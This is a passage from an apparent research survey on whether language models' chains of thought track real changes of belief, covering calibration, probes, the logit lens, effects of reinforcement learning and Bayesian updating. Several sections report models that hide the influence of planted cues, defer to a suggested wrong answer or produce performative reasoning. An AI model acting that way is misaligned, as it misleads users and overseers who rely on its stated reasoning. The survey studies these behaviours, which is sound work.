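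I don't think this shows that their doubts were empty. Token probabilities measure how likely a model's next words are, and a model can assign a very high probability to the words "I'm not sure". The estimates also disagreed with one another: across steps, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the token estimate, 0.21 with the activation estimate and 0.16 with the continuation estimate. None of them tracks the probability of each final answer, so repeating the comparison with forced answers would better test belief in the sense used here.

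### Confidence before and after thinking

A model's confidence before it starts thinking and its confidence after answering are estimates of different things. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, define them as

confidence before = probability of a right answer, given the question

confidence after = probability that this answer is right, given the question, the chain and the answer

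If a model solves a problem in 60 percent of its attempts, its confidence before thinking should be 60 percent. After thinking, its confidence should be higher if the attempt went well and lower if it went badly. Finlay and colleagues trained a 7B and a 30B model to state their confidence before and after thinking. They rewarded the models for initial confidence that matched their success rate over 32 attempts, and for final confidence that matched whether that particular answer was right. The table shows the average confidence of the 30B model.

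| Questions | Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Right | 94% | 87% |
| Mathematics | Wrong | 91% | 65% |
| GPQA Diamond | Right | 89% | 65% |
| GPQA Diamond | Wrong | 89% | 50% |

The model started out far too confident, so a drop in confidence, even on right answers, need not mean that it failed to recognise good reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, its average confidence fell from about 89 percent before thinking to 59 percent afterwards, while its accuracy was 58 percent. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers also widened, from almost nothing to 14 points. This gap is a better sign of a useful update than whether average confidence rose or fell.

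In one chain, the 7B model's confidence fell from 80 to 30 percent after the model found a contradiction in its own work. The question was how many people each person with flu infects per round if 196 have caught it after two rounds. The correct answer is 13, because one person infects 13, and those 14 people infect 13 each. The model used the wrong equation, found that neither 13 nor 14 satisfied it, and answered 14 anyway.

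Models don't learn to state their confidence accurately from the usual reward for right answers. When Finlay and colleagues trained the 7B model with that reward alone, it answered 78.9 percent of mathematics problems correctly. Its calibration error was 0.211, the same as if it had stated 100 percent confidence every time, and its AUC was 0.50, down from 0.64 before this training. This fits the earlier worry that reinforcement learning may make a model more confident about everything. Yoon and colleagues got better results from models not specifically trained to state confidence, but they also instructed the models to assess their confidence step by step.

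### Forecasts that change without the text changing

Written reasoning seems to affect confidence much less when a model forecasts news events. Sarfati and colleagues gave a 32B forecasting model a question and some articles, then compared its answer when the thinking block was empty with its most common answer after reasoning freely. The two answers matched on 67 percent of test questions. Average stated confidence was also nearly the same with and without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

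They conclude that the forecast is largely fixed before reasoning begins. The evidence is strong for stated confidence but harder to judge for the answer itself, because the 67 percent agreement needs a baseline. Two sets of free attempts at the same open-ended question would also sometimes favour different answers. If two such sets agreed 70 percent of the time, the chain would have changed almost none of the answers, but if they agreed 95 percent of the time, it would have changed more than a quarter of them.

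When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning led to the right one 4 percent of the time and to the same wrong one 72 percent of the time. The right answer was usually not among the candidates to which the model assigned a high probability. More reasoning probably can't supply a fact missing from both the articles and the model, so these results may not apply to mathematics.

The test of removing articles used an 8B version of the model. The stated probability moved by more than 5 points in 460 cases. In 107 of these (23 percent), the text changed no more than it would between repeated runs on the same prompt. The output of a probe trained to predict whether the forecast would be right still shifted in these cases, and it moved in the same direction as the forecast 79 percent of the time.

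Some of these shifts may be chance, since each forecast averaged only three attempts. The measure of text change relied on overlapping words and characters, so it could miss a small but important edit. Still, the probe's results suggest that the activations often reflected a change that did not appear in the text. The model acknowledged the influence of articles much more often when the researchers had made them up to mislead it. It adopted and cited the false evidence on 81 percent of questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 2.5 percent.

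### How often second thoughts change the answer

Phrases such as "wait" and "let me double-check" also express doubt, and researchers can count how often a different answer follows. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 chains from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used gpt-oss-120b to find every line that gave a candidate answer, and human checkers accepted 94 percent of a sample of its choices. The answer stayed the same from one candidate to the next more than 90 percent of the time, and in most models it changed from wrong to right less than 2 percent of the time.

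| Model | First candidate right | Final answer right | Tokens after the first candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 29% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 21% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 15% |

The 2 percent figure understates how useful the later text was, because most candidates were already right. On MATH-500, R1-0528's first candidate was wrong 4.8 percent of the time and its final answer 1.6 percent, so two thirds of the errors disappeared. Some of those errors may have been intermediate results that the software wrongly counted as answers. But when Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 97.4 to 94.4 percent, which also suggests that later text corrects a good share of the errors. On the harder AIME 2024, R1-0528 improved only from 89.6 to 90.0 percent.

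The first candidate answer the model writes is not its first guess. In R1-0528 it came after 70 percent of the tokens, on average, and the model may have dropped several ideas by then. This helps explain why Kang and colleagues found so few changes, while Datta and colleagues, who forced answers from the start of the chain, found at least one change in most mathematics chains.

Reinforcement learning mainly improved the first candidate answer, raising its accuracy by 7.7 percentage points in a 7B model and 4.6 in a 32B model. The extra gain from later text grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively. This is some evidence against the prediction that such training teaches models to recover from mistakes. However, both models had already learned from long reasoning chains before the reinforcement learning, and any recovery before the first candidate answer would count towards its accuracy.

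Models may check intermediate results as well as answers. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 label the reflective steps in chains of thought on mathematics problems. For Qwen3-8B, 40 to 58 percent of these steps checked an earlier result, and 85 to 95 percent of the checks found no error. They then built a system that compared each new check with similar past ones and told the model to move on if the past checks had rarely found errors. With this system, the model used up to 20 percent fewer tokens with about the same accuracy. Many checks were therefore unnecessary, and the system could often predict which ones.

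Chains in which a model changes its whole approach are rarer and seem more likely to end in a wrong answer. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) analysed more than a million chains, mostly from a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model at different stages of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o labelled 6.3 percent of them as containing a change of strategy. On mathematics, the 1.5B model was right in 14 percent of chains with such a change and 33 percent of those without.

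Hard problems cause both failures and changes of strategy, which explains part of this difference. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared chains on the same problem, the difference shrank from 18 points to about 8. The rest could arise because a model is more likely to change strategy when an attempt is already going badly, so it doesn't show that changing strategy causes failure.

Prompting a model to reconsider gives better evidence about the effect of reconsidering. The 1.5B model attempted each problem again after a sentence beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider". Its accuracy on mathematics rose from 32 to 41 percent, with 50,574 answers changing from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. The gain combines the effects of the sentence and of a second attempt, but it shows that reconsidering can help a model whose own changes of strategy were associated with failure.

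Their results for R1 are hard to use because the paper puts the rate of R1's strategy changes at 4.96 percent in one table and at most 0.25 percent in the text. It also reports that R1's accuracy on MATH-500 was about 54 percent when no change occurred, while Kang and colleagues measured 98 percent overall for a later version of R1. The test may have cut R1's chains short.

### Why models keep checking

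If most checks change nothing, checking could be a habit unrelated to uncertainty. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied three 32B models (Qwen3, Olmo 3 and R1-Distill-Qwen). The models proposed an answer about six to ten times per chain, but 84 to 89 percent of chains contained only one distinct answer.

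After each proposal, the model was asked to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. Higher confidence correlated weakly with stopping, with a rank correlation of 0.15 across all proposals and 0.22 within a chain. The correlation could not have exceeded about 0.6, because chains contain many proposals and stop only once.

They then averaged the activations separately for high and low stated confidence and used the difference to steer the models. Steering towards high confidence from the middle of a chain led to about four fewer proposals and 1,300 fewer tokens. Steering towards low confidence led to almost five more proposals and 2,500 more tokens. Accuracy changed little. A direction they had derived from stopping and continuing also changed how often the models backtracked, but had little effect on stated confidence. This makes it less likely that the confidence direction was just a signal to stop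 writing.

So something in the activations affects both rechecking and stated confidence, even though the stated number poorly predicts when the model will stop. This is better evidence than counting the word "wait", because "wait" and "but" are both common before and after the commitment boundary.

### Telling a real check from empty text

A check may be a real test even if it doesn't change the answer. Suppose a model makes 100 checks, and its answer is already right in 95 of them. If the checks catch four of the five errors and never reject a right answer, they will confirm 96 answers, of which 95 are right. Passing the check therefore raises the chance of being right from 95 to 99 percent. The model's checks would rarely change its answer or move its confidence much, even though they catch most of its errors.

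If a model's checks were empty text, all 100 out of 100 would confirm its answer. Some checks do seem empty in this way. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tracked an OLMo-3 model's chain of thought on one problem over the course of reinforcement learning. The word "wait" appeared 10 times before this training and 36 times at the end. The model first used it in questions such as "Wait, is that correct?", but by the end it also wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which restates a value that was already correct.

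Researchers can tell the two cases apart by planting errors and measuring how often a check catches them. *FoE* (2026) marks the point just before each reflection begins. A researcher could cut the chain there, replace the result with a wrong one from another of the model's attempts, and make the same change everywhere else the result appears, so that the model cannot copy the right value. The researcher would then have the model continue from that point many times with its check and many times with an instruction to skip it.

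Suppose the model recovers from 70 percent of the planted errors when it checks and 20 percent when it doesn't. The check would then account for 50 percentage points of recovery, even if it had changed nothing in the original chain. If both figures were 20 percent, the check would have no effect on recovery. Running the same comparison with the right result left in place would show how often checking does harm. Replacing the check with filler of the same length would show whether its content matters or only the extra computation.

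Editing a model's thinking section can affect what it does. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested three models that normally included an expected element in over 99 percent of their responses. After the researchers inserted hints into the thinking section, R1 included the element in only 26 or 44 percent of responses, depending on the type of hint, and the two Qwen models did so in less than 15 percent.

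Sampling continuations during a check can also help show whether the check is genuine. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) samples 50 continuations after each step and labels a chain "dip and recover" if most reach the reference answer at the start and end, but no clear majority does at some step in between. A dip during a check would show that the outcome was still open, but a genuine check may produce no dip, because a reliable check of a right answer has a predictable result.

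The closest evidence so far comes from Zhou and colleagues, whose small distilled model usually recovered from false corrections planted in its chains. The model probably did some real checking in its later text, but it may also have copied the right answer, which the researchers had left in place earlier in the chain.

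## Comparing reasoning-trained models with prompted ones

Most of the measurements so far come from reasoning-trained or distilled models studied on their own, so they can't show what the training changed. Lewis-Lim and colleagues gave the same test to prompted, reasoning-trained and distilled models. The prompted models were the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Llama-8B-Instruct. The reasoning-trained models were QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B. The distilled models were three versions of R1 distilled into Qwen backbones of 7B and 32B and a Llama backbone of 8B.

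Lewis-Lim and colleagues took questions from five multiple-choice datasets: CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions), MuSR (story puzzles), LSAT (the American law-school admission test), and GPQA. They wanted to know why a chain of thought had helped little on most of these in earlier work.

### How often the chain changed the first answer

Researchers had each model answer before starting its chain of thought, then compared that answer with its final one. The two answers differed in 25 percent of cases for the instruction-tuned models, 24 percent for the reasoning-trained models and 65 percent for the distilled models. When a reasoning-trained model changed its answer, it was more likely than an instruction-tuned one to be correcting a mistake.

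Across the nine question sets in the five datasets, the chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of about 14 percentage points in the reasoning-trained models and by half a point in the instruction-tuned ones. The instruction-tuned models must therefore have changed almost as many right answers to wrong ones as wrong answers to right ones. If the published change rates weight the question sets equally, at least 14 of every 24 changes in the reasoning-trained models must have been corrections.

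The average also doesn't show the large difference between easy and hard questions. The table gives percent accuracy before and after the chain of thought for three models with the same 32B backbone.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 87 → 86 | 84 → 87 | 19 → 86 |
| StrategyQA | 69 → 78 | 73 → 81 | 47 → 78 |
| LSAT reading comprehension | 87 → 82 | 85 → 90 | 86 → 86 |
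| LSAT analytical reasoning | 34 → 36 | 40 → 93 | 37 → 80 |
| GPQA | 36 → 47 | 40 → 64 | 38 → 61 |

On the analytical reasoning questions, QwQ-32B and its instruction-tuned counterpart started from similar accuracy. QwQ-32B then corrected at least 53 percent of its first answers, while the other model's accuracy rose two points overall. The instruction-tuned model's changes were clearly much less useful, but we can't tell from these figures whether it made fewer of them, because it may have moved from one wrong answer to another.

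The overall rates of 25 and 24 percent are hard to compare because both reasoning-trained models have 32 billion parameters, while two of the three instruction-tuned models are much smaller. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also sampled the reasoning-trained models' chains at a temperature of 0.6 but always took the most probable token from the instruction-tuned models. Sampling probably added a few random changes to the reasoning-trained models' total.

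### Why the distilled models started unsure

Much of the distilled models' 65 percent rate probably comes from first answers that were little better than guesses, which makes it weaker evidence of revision than it appears. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so guessing would score 20 percent, and all three distilled models scored 19 or 20 percent before the chain. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answers 87 percent of these questions correctly without a chain, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is very unlikely to have lost the everyday knowledge this requires. More likely, it still had the knowledge but could not use it when forced to answer immediately.

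The distilled model's results on other questions support this. On LSAT reading comprehension, it scored 86 percent when it answered immediately, and a chain of thought did not raise its score. On the LSAT's logical reasoning questions, a chain of thought raised its score from 79 to 85 percent, and QwQ-32B's from 86 to 92. The chain helped the distilled model about as much as it helped the reasoning-trained QwQ-32B on questions the distilled model could answer immediately.

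Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured the entropy of the first answer, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means an even spread. On CommonsenseQA, it averaged 0.59 for distilled models, 0.14 for instruction-tuned models and 0.13 for reasoning-trained ones. They suggest that imitating R1's worked solutions taught the distilled models to apply procedures to questions that other models answer from memory. A simpler possibility is that the distilled models had too little practice answering without a chain of thought.

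An entropy of 0.59 is odd for models with chance-level accuracy, because a model with no idea of the answer and no other preference would spread its probability evenly and have an entropy close to 1. These models favoured some options but were right no more often than chance, so a preference for certain letters may be involved, as it was in the small Qwen models. Distilled models did not always have the highest entropy. On StrategyQA, the reasoning-trained models averaged 0.72 and the distilled ones 0.46, although only the reasoning-trained models beat guessing before the chain of thought.

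### The shape of the confidence curves

A model can consider an alternative and then return to its first answer, and comparing only its first and final answers would miss this. Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore forced the model to answer after every step and plotted the probability of its final answer at each one.

The instruction-tuned models' curves were mostly flat. They moved more on GPQA, though often without improving the answer. Of the two reasoning-trained models, Qwen3-32B looked much like the instruction-tuned ones on the easier questions outside GPQA, where its curves were also often flat. QwQ-32B's curves moved more, even when the final answer was the same as the first.

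The distilled models' curves rose clearly, often with a sharp jump near the end, frequently at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that these models needed the entire chain to reach their answer. But the jump could also occur because the last step often states the answer. A model that does badly at forced answers could have favoured an option for some time but given it only once the chain stated it. Similarly, the Qwen1.5 models' forced answers became reliable only once the chain included the result. Cutting the chain just before it first states the answer explicitly would help distinguish these explanations.

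### Reading matched pairs with the logit lens

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, avoided forced answers by reading the activations directly. Their instrument, the *logit lens*, uses the conversion that a model normally applies to its top layer to turn activations into word probabilities. The lens applies the same conversion to a lower layer:

lens probabilities at layer ℓ = softmax(U × norm(h at layer ℓ))

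Here h is the list of activations, norm rescales it, U is the model's table of weights for turning activations into token scores, and softmax converts those scores into probabilities. The lens needs no training, so it avoids the labelling problems of a probe. However, it can miss an answer that a lower layer represents in a different form from the top layer. Patchscopes agreed with the lens on about three quarters of steps, and in nearly all the others only Patchscopes found the correct answer.

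At the end of each step, Li and colleagues recorded the lens probability of the correct answer's token. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared anywhere in the text so far. Their agreement measure compares the two:

agreement = share of steps at which both are true or both are false:
(1) the lens probability of the correct answer is above 0.3
(2) the correct answer has appeared in the text

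Suppose the coat chain has five steps, the lens probability of B passes 0.3 at step 2, and the text gives B as the answer at step 4. The two conditions match at steps 1, 4 and 5, so agreement is 0.6. Average agreement across nine models and seven question sets was 0.619.

The measure depends only on the correct answer, so it is a poor guide to chains that end wrong and doesn't show when the model settled on its answer. If the correct answer is B but the model settles on A in the first line and never mentions B, both conditions are false throughout and agreement is 1.0, however performative the chain was. If the model mentions B once to reject it, the text condition becomes true from then on while the lens condition stays false, so agreement falls.

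Li and colleagues paired each of the three Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models with the R1-distilled model of the same size. The last column of the table leaves out the question set on which each pair differed most.

| Size | Qwen2.5-Instruct | R1-distilled | Difference | Difference without one set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.724 | 0.719 | −0.005 | +0.010 |
| 14B | 0.501 | 0.557 | +0.056 | +0.001 |
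| 32B | 0.663 | 0.557 | −0.106 | −0.012 |

The fall at 32B comes almost entirely from MMLU-Pro, where agreement was 0.897 for the instruction-tuned model and 0.231 for the distilled one. The rise at 14B comes from a set about tracking shuffled objects. Differences on the other sets went in both directions and nearly cancelled out.

The MMLU-Pro scores look like the result of a measurement problem. Four of the nine models scored about 0.9, and the other five scored between 0.13 and 0.25. Among the Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models, the 7B and 32B versions were in the high group and the 14B version was in the low one. A gradual property of reasoning is unlikely to produce this split, but a difference in how a model formats its options or its answer easily could. Li and colleagues also report that on MMLU-Pro the correct answer tended to appear in the text before the lens detected it, the opposite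 of the order expected in performative reasoning.

They found a clearer difference in the kinds of mismatch. They call a mismatch a *confabulated step* if the lens probability barely changes during it, and a *contradictory state* if the lens and the text disagree with high confidence. Confabulated steps made up 58 percent of mismatches in the instruction-tuned 32B model and 37 percent in the distilled one, while contradictory states rose from 7 to 29 percent. The number of confabulated steps hardly changed (10,096 to 9,674), so their share fell mainly because the distilled model had many more mismatches of other kinds.

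Li and colleagues also tried to show that the model uses the information the lens detects. They removed the answer token's direction from the activations, which changed up to 55 percent of the 32B distilled model's answers on a planning task from right to wrong or from wrong to right. That figure comes from 20 questions, at the intervention strength with the largest effect. Some of the altered outputs broke down into repeated fragments of the answer word, so part of the effect may come from damage to the model's ability to write the word.

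Even with a better measure, these pairs could only test distillation, not reinforcement learning.

### Admitting that a cue changed the answer

The largest published difference between reasoning-trained and prompted models is in whether they acknowledge that a cue influenced their answers. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) tested this on MMLU questions, with a wider range of cues than Lewis-Lim and colleagues used when they later adapted this kind of test. Mentioning the cue did not by itself count as acknowledging its influence.

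In one example, a model correctly identified the Mississippian culture as the people once called the temple-mound builders. When the prompt added that a Stanford professor favoured Hohokam, one response said that Mississippian seemed to fit best but that the model should respect the professor's choice. Another just said that the Hohokam were the temple-mound builders. Only the first response counts as admitting the cue's influence. The table shows how often models made such admissions for each cue.

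| Cue | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside one option | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model, admitted the professor's influence 7 percent of the time. Admission rates were close to zero for all models when the user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?"

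The cues switched reasoning models' answers about 10 to 30 percent of the time, but answers also changed in 1 to 5 percent of cases for other reasons, such as small differences in the prompt. Some of the switches may therefore have had nothing to do with the cue. A chain of thought that attributed those switches to the cue would be wrong, so the true admission rates are probably somewhat higher than the measured ones.

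Chua and Evans suggest that prompted models learn to omit such influences because their training scores the whole response, and a confident argument may score higher than an admission. When they used GPT-4o as the scorer, it preferred responses that didn't mention the cue. This evidence is indirect because they had no access to the scoring models that developers used.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues found a similar gap with their own cues. Scores, corrected for random switches, ranged from 0 to 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and from 0.33 to 0.72 for reasoning-trained ones. Distilled models mentioned the professor's influence at rates between 0.33 and 0.51, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B almost never mentioned using an answer hidden in the question's metadata.

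Chua and Evans compared final answers to two different prompts, so their results don't measure updating during a chain of thought. In the response that deferred to the professor, the model may have favoured Hohokam as soon as it read the cue, or it may have switched from Mississippian as it wrote. The response reads like a change of mind, but the admission would be the same in either case. The mismatches that Lewis-Lim and colleagues found between admissions and confidence curves therefore don't contradict Chua and Evans's results.

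### One model before and after reinforcement learning

Comparisons between finished models mix reinforcement learning with everything else that their developers did differently. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, came closer to isolating it. They took Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, rewarded it for right answers on 40 kinds of computer-generated puzzle, and measured its chains before and after. They cut each chain at every token and calculated

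importance = average over all cuts of JS(p at the cut, p after the full chain)

where p is the probability of the final answer and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance that is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A model that has its answer before the first word scores close to zero, and one whose answer becomes likely only at the end scores high.

Importance fell on 19 of the 40 puzzles, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. It rose reliably only where training raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. On one matrix puzzle, accuracy improved while the chains shrank to vague plans. This is probably because the model learned to solve many of the puzzles without a chain. Yu and colleagues trained another copy to answer directly, and it matched or slightly beat the chain-trained model on the puzzles where the chain had ended up both unimportant and uninformative. On the rest,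 the chain-trained model's accuracy was 18 points higher.

Reinforcement learning can therefore make reasoning more performative, at least in a small model on narrow tasks. The outcome also depended on the model's earlier training. On eight puzzles with importance near zero, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 64 explanations written by OpenAI's o3-mini before applying reinforcement learning. Importance reached about 0.4 by the end, compared with about 0.05 without the explanations. DeepSeek similarly trained R1 on thousands of readable examples before reinforcement learning, so Yu and colleagues' main result may apply more to models trained like R1-Zero.

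*Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the R1-Zero recipe and found that the model wrote more text after the correct answer first appeared as training progressed. Among attempts at the same question, successful ones also repeated their answer more often than failed ones, so the algorithm was rewarding chains that happened to contain more repetition.

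*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) compared checkpoints (saved versions of one model at different training stages) of Tulu, an open model. The prompt suggested a wrong answer with the words "I think the answer is X." Before reinforcement learning, Tulu gave the suggested answer on 79 percent of arithmetic questions when it answered immediately and on 19 percent when it reasoned first. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 90 and 1 percent. Reasoning helped much less on knowledge questions at both stages, and after reinforcement learning it cut the rate only from 96 to 65 percent. Reasoning can evidently overturn a wrong first answer on questions that require calculation, and reinforcement learning strengthened that effect here, though the samples were small. The chains also rarely acknowledged the suggestion's influence. A keyword search of 109 chains from Tulu and OLMo-2 checkpoints,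 all of which ended in the suggested answer to a knowledge question, flagged two, and neither referred to the suggestion.

There is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning also improves a model's internal representation of whether its reasoning is correct. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, trained probes to detect reasoning mistakes at 13 checkpoints of a 1B model learning grade-school mathematics. The probes' AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84. But the model's accuracy rose only from 58.0 to 61.3 percent, so the training may have been too slight to change much.

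Training a model to imitate long chains of thought may make it easier to predict from its activations whether its answers are correct. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a probe made these predictions much better with activations from R1-Distill-Llama-8B than with those from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The distilled model's probe still did better when only final answers were considered, so its advantage did not depend on the many intermediate answers in the model's long chains.

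### The predictions scored

The table shows scores for the predicted differences between reasoning-trained and prompted models, and for the rival prediction that chains of thought stay performative. The reasons for each prediction appear earlier, with the choice of models and questions.

| Prediction | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| On hard questions, reasoning-trained models change their leading answer more often | Mixed | Overall rates were 24 and 25 percent. QwQ-32B made far more net corrections on hard LSAT questions, but nobody has reported change rates at matched difficulty |
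| Their changes are mostly useful, not just unstable | Supported | Lewis-Lim and colleagues found a gain of about 14 points from the chain, compared with half a point in prompted models |
| Distilled models revise more too | Mixed | They changed 65 percent of first answers, but many of those were little better than guesses |
| Answers lose the lead and regain it more often | Untested | The one study that counted returns included a single R1-style model and cut its chains short |
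| More text follows the settled answer | Mixed | The text after the correct answer grew during training, but prompted models also kept their first answer in three quarters of cases, so the tail's share of the chain may be no larger |
| A length penalty shortens that text | Untested | No matched pair of models with and without the penalty |
| Confidence becomes a better guide to accuracy along the chain | Mixed | Yoon and colleagues found this in finished reasoning models, but tests of reinforcement learning alone found no gain in Bangera and Gupta's probes and a loss in Finlay and colleagues' stated confidence |
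| Written doubts occur near shifts in belief | Mixed | Boppana and colleagues found them in the same chains but not reliably at the same points, and had no prompted model to compare |
| Rival: chains on easy questions stay performative | Supported | R1's probes on MMLU-Redux, Qwen3-32B's flat curves and the low importance that Yu and colleagues measured |

The LSAT results show little change on reading comprehension and a great deal on analytical reasoning, which suggests that the first prediction holds for hard questions and the rival prediction for easy ones. The entries about timing within the chain are the weakest, because comparing first and final answers can't show when a change happened.

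### The comparison nobody seems to have made

The most useful missing experiment would be to train the same kind of attention probe on a prompted version and a reinforcement-trained version of one model, then run both versions on the same questions. Nobody appears to have published it. Boppana and colleagues used attention probes on R1, gpt-oss-120b and four distilled models, but not on prompted versions of them. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* trained attention probes on three reasoning models to predict whether the current answer was temporary or final. On MATH-500, these probes detected the switch from temporary to final within two steps in 98 percent of Qwen3-14B's chains, 92 percent of gpt-oss-20b's and 62 percent of Gemma 4's. Such a probe would also work on questions without fixed options, but this study didn't include prompted versions either.

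Some studies have compared models before and after reinforcement learning, but they didn't test for belief updates. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) ran the same kind of probe on four stages of OLMo-2-7B to find information that the model had to track in its prompt. Accuracy rose from 79 to 95 percent when the base model learned from example responses, then stayed level through reinforcement learning. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* used linear probes to find the carried digits in additions, and the probes worked about equally well before and after reinforcement learning.

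That study also had each version of the model read chains written by the others and then answer. All were more accurate with chains from the reinforcement-trained version, and they did about equally well when reading the same chains. At least for addition, the training had improved the chains the model wrote more than its ability to use them.

Olmo 3 is a good candidate for the missing experiment because its developers released checkpoints from each stage of training, including a 32B branch that writes long chains of thought. The last checkpoint before reinforcement learning and the first one after it would differ only in that training. The instruction-tuned branch could serve as the prompted model. Each version needs its own probe because training changes the activations, and each probe should be trained on the same number of chains.

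Final answers are poor labels for chains that switch answers, so the version that revises more could get the worse probe. Training both probes only on chains whose forced answer never changed would reduce this bias. The experiment would also need a second probe for the option the model is about to mention, as in Han and colleagues' work. A reinforcement-trained model probably names more alternatives, and a belief probe that actually detects upcoming words would register each alternative as a change of belief.

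Having each version read the other's chains would show where any difference comes from. Suppose the answer the probe ranks highest changes in 40 percent of hard chains for the reinforcement-trained version and in 25 percent for the earlier version. If the earlier version's rate rises to 40 percent when it reads the reinforcement-trained version's chains, the extra revision comes from the text. If the rate stays at 25 percent, reinforcement learning has changed how the model responds to what it reads.

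A study of revision should count unfinished chains, because excluding them could remove the chains with the most revisions. In the addition study, the reinforcement-trained version sometimes failed to stop writing, especially on six-digit sums, and the analysis kept only chains that ended on their own.

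## Whether the updates follow the evidence

A model can change its answer often and still update badly, by moving too far, too little or in the wrong direction. The usual standard for a good update is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a hypothesis should have after a new observation:

probability after = probability before × (chance of the observation if the hypothesis is true) ÷ (overall chance of the observation)

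Suppose a car won't start, and a flat battery causes 30 percent of such failures. The headlights are dim in 90 percent of cars with a flat battery and in 10 percent of cars with some other fault. If this car's headlights are dim, the probability of a flat battery becomes

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 ÷ 0.34 = 79 percent

The probability before the observation is the *prior*, and the probability after it is the *posterior*. The calculation is shorter in odds. The prior odds of a flat battery are 3 to 7, and dim headlights are nine times as likely with a flat battery as without one, so the posterior odds are 27 to 7.

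Language models update their beliefs in roughly the right direction even without reasoning training. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had only been pre-trained, with up to about 14 billion parameters. In one example, a speaker expresses a preference for social observers and then begins to name a favourite author. The study measured how far this remark shifted the model's odds between Shakespeare and Jane Austen. It compared that shift with the one Bayes' rule required, given the probability the model itself assigned to the remark when each author was the favourite. Across ten models of different sizes, the correlation between actual and required shifts ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 and generally rose with size.

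But all ten models updated their beliefs too little. In the best one, the logarithm of the odds moved about 0.48 times as far as it should have. At that rate, dim headlights would raise the probability of a flat battery to 55 percent instead of 79 percent.

### Thinking without new observations

Bayes' rule applies when a reasoner learns something new, but a chain of thought usually adds only computation on what the prompt already contained. The coat question includes everything needed to answer it, and the rule assumes that a reasoner already knows every consequence of the given facts. A perfect Bayesian reasoner would therefore assign option B a probability of 100 percent before the first word of the chain. This means we cannot use the rule to judge whether a rise from 25 to 70 percent halfway through the arithmetic was the right size.

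We could treat the result of each calculation as an observation, since the model doesn't know it in advance. But a chain that keeps restating one argument could count the same evidence more than once. If the driver looks at the dim headlights again and multiplies the odds by nine again, the probability of a flat battery rises to 97 percent, although the second look added nothing. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found a similar weakness when models read documents, as paraphrases of one document often moved their beliefs nearly as much as separate documents did.

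A model can also repeat its errors after further reasoning. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, had Qwen3-8B answer questions directly and then with a full chain of thought. When the direct answer was wrong, the model gave the same wrong answer after reasoning 26 percent of the time on MMLU-Pro and 62 percent of the time on MuSR's story puzzles. Part of that difference is probably because MuSR has fewer options per question, which makes two wrong answers more likely to match.

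Shen and Yao also looked at questions where a confident answer partway through the chain differed from the final one. They removed the labels and asked the model to choose between the two answers. It chose the final answer more than 95 percent of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, the model chose it 7 percent of the time on MMLU-Pro and never on MuSR. Shen and Yao interpret this as a preference for answers that follow longer reasoning. The model may instead have solved the problem again and made the same mistake. Either way, the model's later choice was poor evidence about its original judgment.

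### The Martingale Score

Even without new observations, a reasoner should not be able to predict which way its belief will move. If it expects to be more convinced later, it should be more convinced now.

This is the martingale property, which exact outcome forecasts have automatically. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether beliefs expressed in a model's reasoning have it too. They fitted a straight line through many pairs of beliefs:

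change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error

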